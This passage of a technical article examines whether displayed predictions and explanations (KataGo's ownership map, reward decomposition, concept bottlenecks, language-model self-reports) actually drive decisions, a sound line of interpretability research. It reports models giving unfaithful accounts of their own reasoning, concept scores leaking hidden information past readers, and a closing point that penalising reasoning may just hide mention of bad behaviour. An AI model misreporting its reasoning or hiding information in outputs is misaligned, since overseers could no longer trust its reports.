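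Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to walk across a small grid to a goal while avoiding dangerous objects. Beside it they trained two "influence predictors", separate networks that learned from the agent's experience. One estimates how strongly the goal bears on each possible action, and the other does the same for the dangers. For a source of reward c, the training target is

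$$U_c(s_t,a_t)=|r^c_{t+1}|+\gamma\max_{a'}U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

where r is the reward from that source and γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a danger of size 1 has an influence of 1 if the next step leads into it and 0.73 if it is three steps further on.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers subtracted the danger estimate from the goal estimate for each action and checked whether the agent took the action with the highest result. It did so 72% of the time. A classifier trained to guess the action from the two estimates was right 76% of the time. When at least one estimate was above 0.1, the subtraction matched the agent's action 83% of the time.

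These figures show that the predictors learned a good deal about the same task, but the agent never uses them, so deleting both would not change the steps it takes. The figures are also hard to judge without a baseline. If an agent walks straight ahead in 70% of its steps, always guessing "straight ahead" would do nearly as well.

The predictors can still help people anticipate what an agent will do. In a study of 81 people, Alabdulkarim and colleagues gave one group short explanations based on the predictors, for example that a route passed close to dangerous blue objects. In that group, 86% correctly predicted both of the agent's later choices, compared with 55% of people given no explanation.

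A forecaster can use the decision-maker's own features without affecting its decisions. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) trains forecasters for controllers whose own training is finished, including a controller that picks the picture quality of a streamed video. For each quality the controller could pick, the forecaster separately predicts the future reward for a good picture, the penalty for changes in quality and the penalty for stalling. The forecaster takes some of the controller's internal features as input, but the controller doesn't use its predictions.

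Patel and colleagues measure what they call fidelity by comparing these forecasts with the rewards that follow when the controller runs on new recordings of network conditions. This tests whether the forecasts are accurate. Suppose the controller lowers the quality whenever the last piece of video arrived slowly, and never estimates the risk of stalling. The forecaster could still correctly predict that high quality would cause a stall. Such stalls might explain why training favoured the rule, but the controller would follow it even when there was no danger of a stall.

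### Training on one output can change another

KataGo played worse when Wu trained it without the ownership and score targets, so those targets shaped its decisions. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) shows more precisely what such a target can change. Their agents had to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could succeed by using any one of the three.

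The researchers also trained some agents to produce a sentence explaining why the object was right, always by referring to the same property, such as shape. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and another in texture. Agents without explanations tended to choose by colour. Agents that had learned to refer to one property in their explanations chose by it more than 85% of the time, although the rewards had never favoured it over the others.

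Learning to explain therefore determined which property the agents acted on. But the sentence was only an output, so the agent would have chosen the same object if someone had changed "shape" to "colour" in the sentence during a test, or removed the explanation head. Retraining a system without a target shows how the target affected learning, but not whether the output affects decisions when the system runs.

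Training two outputs together doesn't always help either of them. When Patel and colleagues trained a forecaster jointly with a controller for internet traffic, giving more weight to the controller made the forecasts worse. Giving more weight to the forecaster made the controller worse without improving the forecasts. They suspect the forecaster's targets were too noisy because they kept shifting as the controller learned.

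### How KataGo's outputs are connected

KataGo's paper describes its network in enough detail to work out which outputs could affect which others. The ownership map and the win probability both come from the same 48 numbers per point, which Wu calls V. (This is not the V(c) of the search formula.) The predicted ownership of point i is

$$\hat o_i=\tanh(w\cdot V_i)$$

Here w is a list of 48 learned weights, and tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. The branch that predicts the winner receives only the average of each of the 48 numbers over the board and two rescaled copies of these averages, which help the network adjust to different board sizes. On a 19-by-19 board, the copies are always 0.5 and 0.15 times the averages, so they add no information about the position.

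It makes no difference whether one averages first or applies the weights first:

$$w\cdot\bar V=\frac{1}{361}\sum_{i=1}^{361} w\cdot V_i$$

The outcome branch therefore receives everything needed to compute the average of the ownership map before squashing. This can differ from the average of the squashed map shown on screen. For example, two points with values of 0.5 and 0.5 before squashing have the same average as two points with values of 3 and −2. After squashing, the first pair averages 0.46, which leans towards the player to move, and the second averages 0.02, which is almost even.

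The outcome branch doesn't have to use this average. If V had only two numbers per point, training might produce a network in which the map depends only on the first number and the win probability only on the average of the second. Both outputs could be accurate, because the trunk computes both numbers from the same board. But changing the first number at a corner group would turn the group from alive to dead on the map without changing the win probability. The real network probably doesn't separate the two so cleanly, since territory is useful for predicting the winner, but the network diagram doesn't show how much the two outputs depend on the same numbers.

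Editing V is one way to find out, but the result is easy to misread. Suppose an experimenter adds a list of 48 numbers, d, to V at the eighteen points of a corner group. Before squashing, the map changes by w·d at each of those points. For a small edit, the win probability changes by about

$$\frac{18}{361}\,g\cdot d$$

where g lists how sensitive the win probability is to each of the 48 averages. Unless g happens to be a multiple of w, some edits change the map but not the win probability, and others change the win probability but not the map. If an edit changes both, the experimenter has not yet shown that the win probability depends on ownership, because the same edit may have changed other information too. She needs to compare it with edits of the same size that leave the map alone.

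Editing V cannot change the policy, because the policy head takes its input directly from the trunk, not from V. When KataGo plays without search, it chooses moves from the policy alone, and the policy and ownership heads share only the trunk. Testing whether ownership affects the policy would therefore require editing the trunk.

With search, an edit to V can change the move, because the search uses the predicted outcome to rate each position. But editing V only for the current board would do little, since the search compares the positions after each move. The edit would have to apply to those positions and affect some moves more than others, because raising every evaluation by the same amount would leave the ranking of the moves about the same.

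### Predictions that KataGo's search uses

The predicted score appears on the same screen as the ownership map, and it does affect play. As well as trying to win, KataGo tries to gain points. In the design that Wu published, the search rates a final score x, for a player on a board of width b, as

$$u(x)=\pm1+0.4\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\Big(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\Big)$$

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and $x_0$ is the mean final score that the network predicts for the current position. Because the final score is still unknown, the search uses the network's predicted mean and standard deviation of the score to estimate the average of the second term.

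Suppose two moves give the same chance of winning, but one leads to positions with a predicted score five points above $x_0$. If we ignore the uncertainty in the score, those five points add 0.066 to the rating, as much as an extra 3.3 percentage points of win probability. Lowering the predicted score of those positions could therefore make KataGo choose the other move. The score prediction is faithful by construction because it helps determine which move KataGo chooses, a role the ownership map does not have.

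A later output enters the search too. According to KataGo's account of its methods, the network forecasts the value that the search will find over roughly the next six turns, and another head predicts the squared error of this forecast. The target for the error head is

$$\Big(\hat v_t-(1-\lambda)\sum_{t'\ge t}\lambda^{t'-t}\,v_{t'}\Big)^2$$

where $\hat v_t$ is the forecast at turn t, $v_{t'}$ is the value the search finds at turn t', and λ is about 5/6, so later turns count for less. The predicted error is low in calm positions, rises when a fight breaks out and falls again when the fight is over.

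Since June 2021, KataGo's search has given less weight to evaluations with a high predicted error. Suppose the search has evaluated two positions that could follow a move. The network rates one at 0.8 with a predicted error of 0.1 and the other at 0.4 with a predicted error of 0.4. The plain average is 0.6, but weighting each rating by the inverse of its predicted error gives 0.72. An alternative move worth 0.65 would beat the plain average but not the weighted one, so changing only the error predictions can change KataGo's move.

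KataGo's *Releases* page estimates that the version with this change was about 75 Elo stronger than the previous one, enough to win about 61% of games. Other search improvements, including a new way of deciding how widely to explore, contributed to that gain, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the error head alone. Later versions also report the error estimates, so users can see a number that helps determine the move.

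The same head affects training. Since June 2023, KataGo has had an "optimistic" policy head, which learns mainly from positions that turned out much better than the network predicted. The predicted error determines what counts as much better. If the result exceeds the prediction by 0.4, the position gets about 82% of the full training weight when the predicted error is 0.2, but only about 18% when it is 0.4 (counting only the value, not the score). The search then uses this policy to decide which moves to explore.

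An output can influence the move and still be badly wrong. In the ring games, KataGo's win estimate often stayed above 99% until just before the capture. In a training game like these, the value six turns later would nearly always match the forecast, so the error head's target would be close to zero for most of the game. A head trained on such games would predict low errors, and the search would give the mistaken evaluations extra weight.

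### When the policy and the value disagree

Two outputs can contradict each other even when they share a trunk and both guide the search. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) studies AlphaZero, the DeepMind method on which KataGo's training is based. AlphaZero's loss rewards an accurate policy and an accurate value separately, with no term that requires them to agree. The researchers trained small versions of AlphaZero on games that computers have solved completely, so they could compare every prediction with the truth.

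AlphaZero soon learned to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but in about 4% of all legal positions its value estimate was close to the opposite of the true result. In some of these positions, the policy chose the winning move while the value estimate predicted a loss. The worst errors were in positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training. The errors didn't show in its play because search allowed it to play perfectly without an accurate value for every position.

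To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues turned the values into a second set of move probabilities:

$$\pi_v(a)=\frac{e^{v(s_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s_b)}}$$

Here $v(s_a)$ is the value of the position after move a. They compared this with $\pi_p$, the probabilities that AlphaZero gives the moves after its search, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D=\sum_a \pi_p(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi_p(a)}{\pi_v(a)}$$

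This measure is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. It averaged 1.41 in tic-tac-toe on a 4-by-4 board and 0.975 in Connect Four. The averages fell to 0.327 and 0.425 when the researchers used a training method that sometimes chose moves by their values and added training on rotated, mirrored and colour-swapped boards.

Those averages come from positions chosen because AlphaZero judged them badly, so they don't describe ordinary play. To find these positions, the researchers made AlphaZero play the move it considered worst, over 100,000 games, and kept the endgame positions where its value estimate was far from the truth. They kept about 10,000 positions in one game and 53,000 in the other.

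The measure can also be high when nothing is wrong. Suppose one of five legal moves wins, the other four lose, and the values are exactly right (1 and −1). If the policy gives the winning move all its probability, D is still 0.43, because the formula for $\pi_v$ gives that move only 65%. If all five moves win and the policy always picks the same one, D is 1.61, more than the average for the 4-by-4 game. The positions where AlphaZero chose a winning move and predicted a loss are therefore better evidence of a contradiction than the averages.

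AlphaZero's policy and value both directly affect play, but sharing a trunk didn't keep them consistent. A player therefore can't count on KataGo's ownership map and policy to agree in unusual positions either.

### Changing the inside of a network

Activation patching, the method behind the ladder test on Leela Zero, is the most direct test of what a decision depends on. Researchers copy some of the network's internal numbers from a run on one input into a run on a nearly identical one. If the output changes a lot, it depends on information in those numbers.

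Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used this method on Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. They switched off its search to test whether the network alone considers future moves. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

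The network keeps separate internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test one square at a time. They chose 22,500 puzzles that the full network solved and a smaller version did not. For each puzzle, they made a second board with one small change that strongly affected the full network's choice but barely affected the smaller one's. The difference between the boards was therefore more likely to matter for calculation and not just for general appearance.

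They then copied the numbers for a single square from the altered board to the original. At the tenth of 15 layers, copying the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. They compared this with the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the one where the first move lands. Copying that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

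Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that often moves information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Removing this connection lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the same unit's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

This study is a good example of how to test an auxiliary prediction. The researchers predicted specifically where the information would be, measured its effect on the decision itself, and compared that with the effect of changing other squares. They used puzzles chosen to be difficult for a weaker network, so the results don't show that the network they studied looks ahead in every position. The effects were also weaker when the first two moves landed on different squares.

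A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy when the network identified a single best line of play. On its own, this would have shown only that the information was there, not that it affected the network's choice of move. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports that a probe could perfectly read whose turn it was from language models trained on board games, but that pushing the middle layers along the direction representing the turn did not by itself determine the move.

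A similar test of KataGo would start with two boards that differ by a single stone, which decides whether a corner group lives or dies. The researcher would find the part of the trunk's activity that predicts ownership, copy only that part from one board's run into the other's, and check whether the policy becomes more likely to defend the group. As a control, she would copy an equally large part of the activity that leaves the ownership map unchanged. If only the ownership part affected the policy, that would be strong evidence that the map reflects something KataGo uses. Wang and colleagues' boards with complete and broken rings would be natural pairs for this test, but nobody appears to have published one for the ownership map.

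The result of one successful patch might not hold in other circumstances. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) points out that the effect of one part of a network may change when an earlier part changes. In Go, for example, the features of a corner group might affect the move when the rest of the board is quiet but not during a bigger fight elsewhere.

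Their test measures the output Y with two settings of the earlier part (u and u') and two of the later part (d and d'):

$$[Y(u',d')-Y(u',d)]-[Y(u,d')-Y(u,d)]$$

If the later component has an effect of 0.5 before the earlier component changes and 0.1 afterwards, the difference is −0.4, and the first measurement was a poor guide. If the effect is the same both times, the difference is zero. Kadu and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a well-studied group of components that helps it fill in the right name in a sentence about two people. Changing the earlier component altered the later one's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, and this finding held on new prompts. The single measurement was reliable there, but researchers would have to check this separately for other networks.

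### What language models report about themselves

A language model can answer correctly but wrongly describe how it reached the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

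Both methods give 95, so checking the answer could not have revealed which one the model used. The difference could still matter to an overseer who wants to know where the model is likely to go wrong. If she believes the model's description of its method, she will look for mistakes in carrying, but the model could fail because its rough estimate was off.

Explanations can nevertheless contain real information about a model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests how much they help other models predict what the model will do in similar cases. If A is the share of correct predictions, the score is

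$$\frac{A_{\text{with explanation}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

An improvement from 80% to 86% removes 30% of the errors, so the score is 0.3. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37.

The explanations also worked better than ones written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation draws on information about itself that other models lack. But this evidence still comes from prediction, not intervention. An explanation that described the school method of addition would pass the same kind of test even if the model added numbers another way.

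Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predicting model got the related case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so the stated principle can't have determined both choices.

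In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), researchers also intervened on the signals behind a model's stated confidence. They disrupted how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, processed the answer it had given, then restored its original activity at one position in the text at a time. Restoring the position where the model was about to state its confidence recovered the original confidence almost completely. Restoring the position just after the answer recovered part of it, and restoring the position after that did almost nothing.

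The pattern suggests that the model assesses its answer soon after writing it, stores the result and retrieves it when it has to state its confidence as a number. The paper treats this as one of several mechanisms that may contribute. The number is more than a stock phrase because it depends on internal activity connected with that answer.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activity. To find the direction v, the researchers compared the activity in answers to the same question that stated different levels of confidence, then averaged the differences over many questions. They replaced the activity h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This can show that a direction affects the stated confidence. But a strong push can produce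 activity that never occurs in normal use, so the size of the effect may be a poor measure of how much the model ordinarily relies on that direction.

Finding the cause of a stated confidence doesn't show whether that confidence affects what the model does. A language model writes from left to right, so its activity just after an answer can't have influenced that answer, but it could influence a later decision, such as whether to look up a doubtful fact. Researchers could test this by lowering the internal confidence signal after the model has answered, leaving the text unchanged, and checking whether the model looks up the fact more often.

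## Models that must decide through their predictions

Researchers can patch a network's activations to test whether its decision depends on its predictions, but that dependence may not exist. A developer can instead build it in by having the system compute its decision from the predictions it displays. Changing a prediction then changes the input to the decision. If KataGo worked this way, it would compute its win probability from the ownership map, and a player could mark a group as dead and see whether KataGo still recommended the same move.

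### A value made of named parts

Many reinforcement learning agents choose by action value, Q(s, a). This is the total future reward the agent predicts if it takes action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. When a racing agent swerves, Q shows that it rated the swerve highly, but not whether it was heading for the goal or avoiding a crash. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into named types and train a separate value for each type c. The agent takes the action with the highest total:

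$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The strategy-game agent that Anderson and colleagues showed to people chose its targets in this way.

In an invented example, an agent is landing a rocket and can fire its main engine or do nothing.

| Type of reward | Fire the engine | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash penalty | −10 | −30 | +20 |
| Safe landing bonus | 75 | 60 | +15 |
| Staying upright | 5 | 2 | +3 |
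| Fuel | −30 | −8 | −22 |
| Distance from the pad | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| Total | 44 | 31 | +13 |

The agent fires because the advantages outweigh the disadvantages by 13. Raising the predicted fuel penalty for firing by more than 13 would make the agent do nothing instead.

Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten such a list to the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages. The disadvantages here total 25, so the lower crash penalty (20) doesn't outweigh them alone, but it does when combined with the landing bonus (35 together). They then add the fewest disadvantages that make both advantages necessary. Fuel is enough, because its 22 points would outweigh the lower crash penalty alone.

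The component values forecast the agent's future correctly only if they all assume the same future behaviour. After each step, Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore move every component towards

$$r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+),\qquad a^+=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

where r_c is the reward of type c just received, s' is the new state, γ discounts later rewards and a⁺ is the action with the highest total. An older method, called hybrid reward architecture, lets each component assume that the agent will next do whatever is best for that component. In a small grid world, an agent trained with the older method stood beside a treasure worth 15 and kept walking into a wall. Its gold component assumed that it would later fetch some gold, and its treasure component assumed that it would later take the treasure, so hitting the wall seemed to be worth both. Taking the treasure ended the game and was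 worth only 15.

That agent's displayed values fully determined its choices but described a future that didn't happen. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that their own method reaches the correct component values if the agent stores a separate number for every state and action, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

The breakdown also exposed mistakes that a total would have hidden. In the game Lunar Lander, the agents' choices depended almost entirely on "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning. This was true even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should matter most. Agents trained with the older method also gave large positive values to rewards that could only be negative. The researchers traced this error to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights.

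*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to agents in which one network, the policy, chooses actions and a separate critic estimates their value. The components of the critic's estimate influence how the policy learns, but the policy can act without them, so it is guaranteed to depend on them only during training.

### Recovering the parts afterwards

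Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that nobody can in general train an ordinary agent and then work out from its learned values what it expected to happen, although this would be easier than training it to decide through its predictions. In their example, an agent first goes up or down and then makes a second move. On either route, the better second move earns 2 and the other earns 1. Both first moves therefore have a value of 2, and the value of the starting position doesn't show which route the agent expects to take.

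The argument shows that no method always works, but it applies to agents with several equally good policies, and only to what one can infer from the values. A network's internal activity may contain more information, as it did in the chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied. One could also watch the agent act, but what it does can differ from what it learned to expect. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. Its learned expectations exaggerated the risk of going over 21, which explained why it stopped drawing cards too early.

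To record such expectations, they train a "belief map" H alongside Q. For each state and action, H(s, a) lists how often the agent expects to reach every later state and take each action there. Whenever Q changes, H changes by the same kind of rule:

$$H(s,a)\leftarrow H(s,a)+\alpha\big(1_{s,a}+\gamma H(s',a^*)-H(s,a)\big)$$

Here α is the learning rate, 1_{s,a} counts the current visit, and a* is the action with the highest Q in the next state. If R lists the reward for every state and action, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up gives

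$$H(s,a)\cdot R=Q(s,a)$$

In the example with two routes, H has a 1 for going up and a 1 for the better move after it, so the sum is 1 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. Going down also gives 2, but from different entries, so H distinguishes the routes.

The proof is by induction. Q and H are tables that both start at zero, so the equation holds at first, and each update preserves it. The proof also requires the reward to depend only on the state and action. Yau and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for deep networks, whose random starting weights break the equation before training begins. Updates wouldn't preserve the equation either, because adjusting a network's weights changes its output for many states at once, and two separate networks won't change by matching amounts. The deep versions still produced plausible maps of a taxi's route, but these were only approximations.

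Even with tables, where H is guaranteed to agree with the values behind the decision, deleting H would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged because it plays no part in choosing actions.

### Deciding from predicted features

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, make the decision depend on the forecast. Their agent predicts features of its own future, such as the damage each type of unit will do to each base in a strategy game, and computes the action value from those predictions alone:

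$$Q(s,a)=C\big(Q_F(s,a)\big)$$

Q_F is the list of predicted features, and C is a learned function that combines them. Training uses errors in predicted reward to adjust only C. It adjusts the feature predictions only to match what happened to the features, so it can't distort them to improve the agent's choices.

If C is a weighted sum, each feature's contribution is easy to read off. For other functions, Lin and colleagues move gradually from the rejected action's predictions $x_b$ to the chosen action's predictions $x_a$ and average the effect of each feature along the way:

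$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)=\sum_i \theta_i\,(x_{a,i}-x_{b,i}),\qquad \theta_i=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}\big(x_b+t(x_a-x_b)\big)\,dt$$

Suppose C multiplies two features, which are 4 and 3 for the chosen action and 2 and 1 for the other. The action values are then 12 and 2. The formula gives θ = 2 for the first feature and 3 for the second. Each feature differs by 2 between the actions, so the features contribute 4 and 6, which add up to the difference of 10. Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if it adds up in this way. But changing the first feature from 2 to 4 and then the second from 1 to 3 gives contributions of 2 and 8, which also add up to 10, so the division among the features is partly a matter of convention.

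The design hardly reduced performance. In Lunar Lander and in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the agents' final performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of ordinary agents over ten training runs. In the strategy game, an agent with 17 features won nearly every game against the opponent it had trained against. An agent with the same 17-number bottleneck but no training on the features failed to learn.

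The explanations also revealed a flaw in the Cart Pole agent. Near the right edge of the track, the agent pushed the cart left, mainly because of the cart's position. In the mirror image, it pushed left again, towards the edge, and the explanation showed that the pole's angle had outweighed the cart's closeness to the edge. The agent had apparently practised too little near the left edge.

### Concept bottlenecks

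Image classifiers can use the same structure. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the species from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the prediction as

$$\hat y=f(g(x))$$

where g turns the image x into concept scores and f turns those scores into a label. They tested the design on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, and on 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs.

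The two stages were trained in three ways. Independent training trains f on the true concepts. Sequential training trains g first, then freezes it and trains f on its predicted scores. Joint training trains both at once to reduce the label error plus λ times the concept error. The table compares these with an ordinary classifier and with one that predicts the concepts only as auxiliary outputs, as KataGo does with ownership.

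| Model | Birds misclassified | Must the label depend on the concept scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 17.5% | It has none |
| Concepts as auxiliary outputs | 16.2% | No |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | Yes |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | Yes |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | Yes |

The auxiliary outputs helped accuracy most, but editing them would not change the label. In a bottleneck model, an expert can correct a concept and get a new prediction. Correcting just two concepts per x-ray reduced the typical error in the severity grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale of 0 to 3. When the researchers changed the backgrounds that went with each bird species, the ordinary classifier got 62.7% of the birds wrong, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck.

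### Scores that carry more than their names

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested joint bottlenecks with only one of the ten x-ray concepts. Predicting the grade from that concept's true value gave a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. Their score for the single concept must have contained information about the grade that the concept's true value doesn't, which researchers call leakage.

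Leakage can require only tiny errors in the auxiliary predictions. Suppose a Go program must compute its win probability from its ownership map. In the earlier position with two undecided regions, the correct ownership value is 0 at every point in both, but Black's chance of winning can be 0.5, 0.25 or 0, depending on how the outcomes of the two regions are linked. The network could output 0.01, 0 or −0.01 at these points to mark which case it is. A player reading the map would see both regions as even in all three cases. An error of 0.01 adds about 0.00005 to the average ownership loss at such a point. If the three cases are equally common, knowing which one applies lowers the average loss for predicting the winner by about 0.14, so joint training would reward this encoding.

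Leakage doesn't require joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that included neither. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The true answer to both questions was always no, so it couldn't help with this task, but the second network was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores varied with the digit's shape, which helps identify the digit.

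In another experiment, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had scores for only two. Predicting the label from the true values of those two gives an AUROC of 0.875, because they determine the label when they agree but give no information about it when they differ. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of about 0.75.

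*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the scores ĉ add about the label y once the true concepts c are known:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the label y that remains once the concepts c are known. With two of the three concepts known, the label is a coin toss half the time, so H(y | c) is 0.5 bits. The model with an AUROC of 0.999 leaked nearly all 0.5 bits. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that a concept score with this much leakage can no longer be read as the probability that the concept is present.

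Margeloiu and colleagues also checked which parts of the image affected each score. The whole bird affected the wing pattern score, even with independent training. This is weaker evidence of a problem, because the researchers suspect that their methods for locating these effects do not work well on bottleneck models.

### Remedies and what they cost

In independent training, f learns from the true concepts, so its training does not encourage it to use hidden information. Margeloiu and colleagues thought this might be the only version that works as intended. It raised the error on birds from 19.9% to 24.0%. On x-rays, where the ten concepts nearly determine the grade, the error rose only slightly, from 0.418 to 0.435.

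Another option is to round each score to yes or no, which *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) calls a hard label. Rounding removes any information hidden in the decimals, but a combination of answers can still work as a code. The 112 yes-or-no answers can hold up to 112 bits, and identifying one of 200 species takes less than 8. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the images.

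They also tried giving the model spare, unnamed scores to hold whatever the concepts left out. These scores did not reliably capture the missing concept, and they sometimes carried information about the named concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a stricter version that trains the unnamed channel against an adversary to remove concept information from it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead penalizes each score for holding information beyond its own concept.

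Some newer designs change the form of the bottleneck. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the scores with a written caption and separately trains a text classifier on it. A caption is easy to read, though its choice of words could still act as a code. As *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes, concept labels for every training image are expensive, so "label-free" models do without them.

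Removing all leakage may be the wrong aim. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model without a concept for scales will have trouble recognizing reptiles unless it gets that information another way. He proposes allowing leakage but training the model to predict well when someone replaces all its concept scores with the correct values. This is reasonable for an expert who wants to correct the model, but it helps less if she wants to know why the model made a decision, because part of the reason isn't captured by any named concept. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with missing concepts can't fully explain its predictions either.

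### A bottleneck in a language model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a concept layer into Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that writes by filling in masked words. Just before the output, the layer splits the network's activity h into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

The first part combines directions for more than 33,000 named concepts, the second combines directions for a larger number of unnamed ones, and ε is what remains. The output layer is linear, so the score of any candidate word y splits exactly as well:

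$$\ell_y=\hat k\cdot W_y+\hat u\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

An exact split is easy to achieve because ε is defined as the remainder. Any model with a linear output layer could be split this way, even along random directions. The share of the score that comes from named concepts is what matters. If a word's score of 6.0 consisted of 2.5 from named concepts, 3.3 from unnamed ones and 0.2 from the remainder, an overseer would have names for less than half of it. Madsen and colleagues randomly switch off the remainder during training so that the model relies on it less, and they penalize overlap between the named and unnamed parts.

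The names themselves rest on fairly loose labels. An AI annotator marks which concepts appear in a passage, without saying where. During training, the model's probability that a concept appears somewhere in the passage is

$$1-\prod_t (1-k_t)$$

where $k_t$ is the concept's activation at word t, taken over the masked words. An activation of only 0.05 at each of 50 words gives 0.92. The model can therefore satisfy the label without activating the concept strongly at any word.

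Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer, but in separate experiments with and without it, the layer reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow as the researchers increased the computation.

Madsen and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness from semantic faithfulness. For example, a component labelled "sports" might also encode gender. The display would correctly predict the effect of turning the component down, but the label would be incomplete. The architecture can guarantee that the output depends on the component, but whether the label is accurate needs separate evidence.

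A useful test is to replace the model's predicted concepts with the true ones. If accuracy improves, the model is using the concepts at least roughly as their names suggest, although some leakage may remain. Koh and colleagues ran this test on an x-ray model that they had trained to prioritize accurate grades far above accurate concepts. Every grade the model gave depended on its ten concept scores, but replacing those scores with the true values made its grades slightly less accurate.

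## What training pressure does to the predictions

A network's structure can force a decision to depend on a prediction, as in Koh and colleagues' x-ray model, but training determines what the prediction means. Developers train such predictions in three main ways.

| How developers train the prediction | Example | What improves the model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Only against what later happens | KataGo's ownership map | More accurate forecasts |
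| In one reward together with the decision | A model rewarded for correct answers and for accurate confidence in them | More accurate forecasts, or decisions whose results are easier to forecast |
| With a penalty for what it shows | A model that loses reward if its reasoning mentions a shortcut | Better behaviour, or less mention of bad behaviour |

KataGo is not rewarded for choosing moves that make its ownership map accurate. If it were, it could raise its reward by settling every group early, even when that lost points, because the ownership of settled territory is easy to predict. Similarly, training KataGo's error head does not change the value estimate.

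### Why a true forecast scores best

Suppose a model states a confidence q in a claim that has a probability p of being true. The Brier score is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. On average it is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

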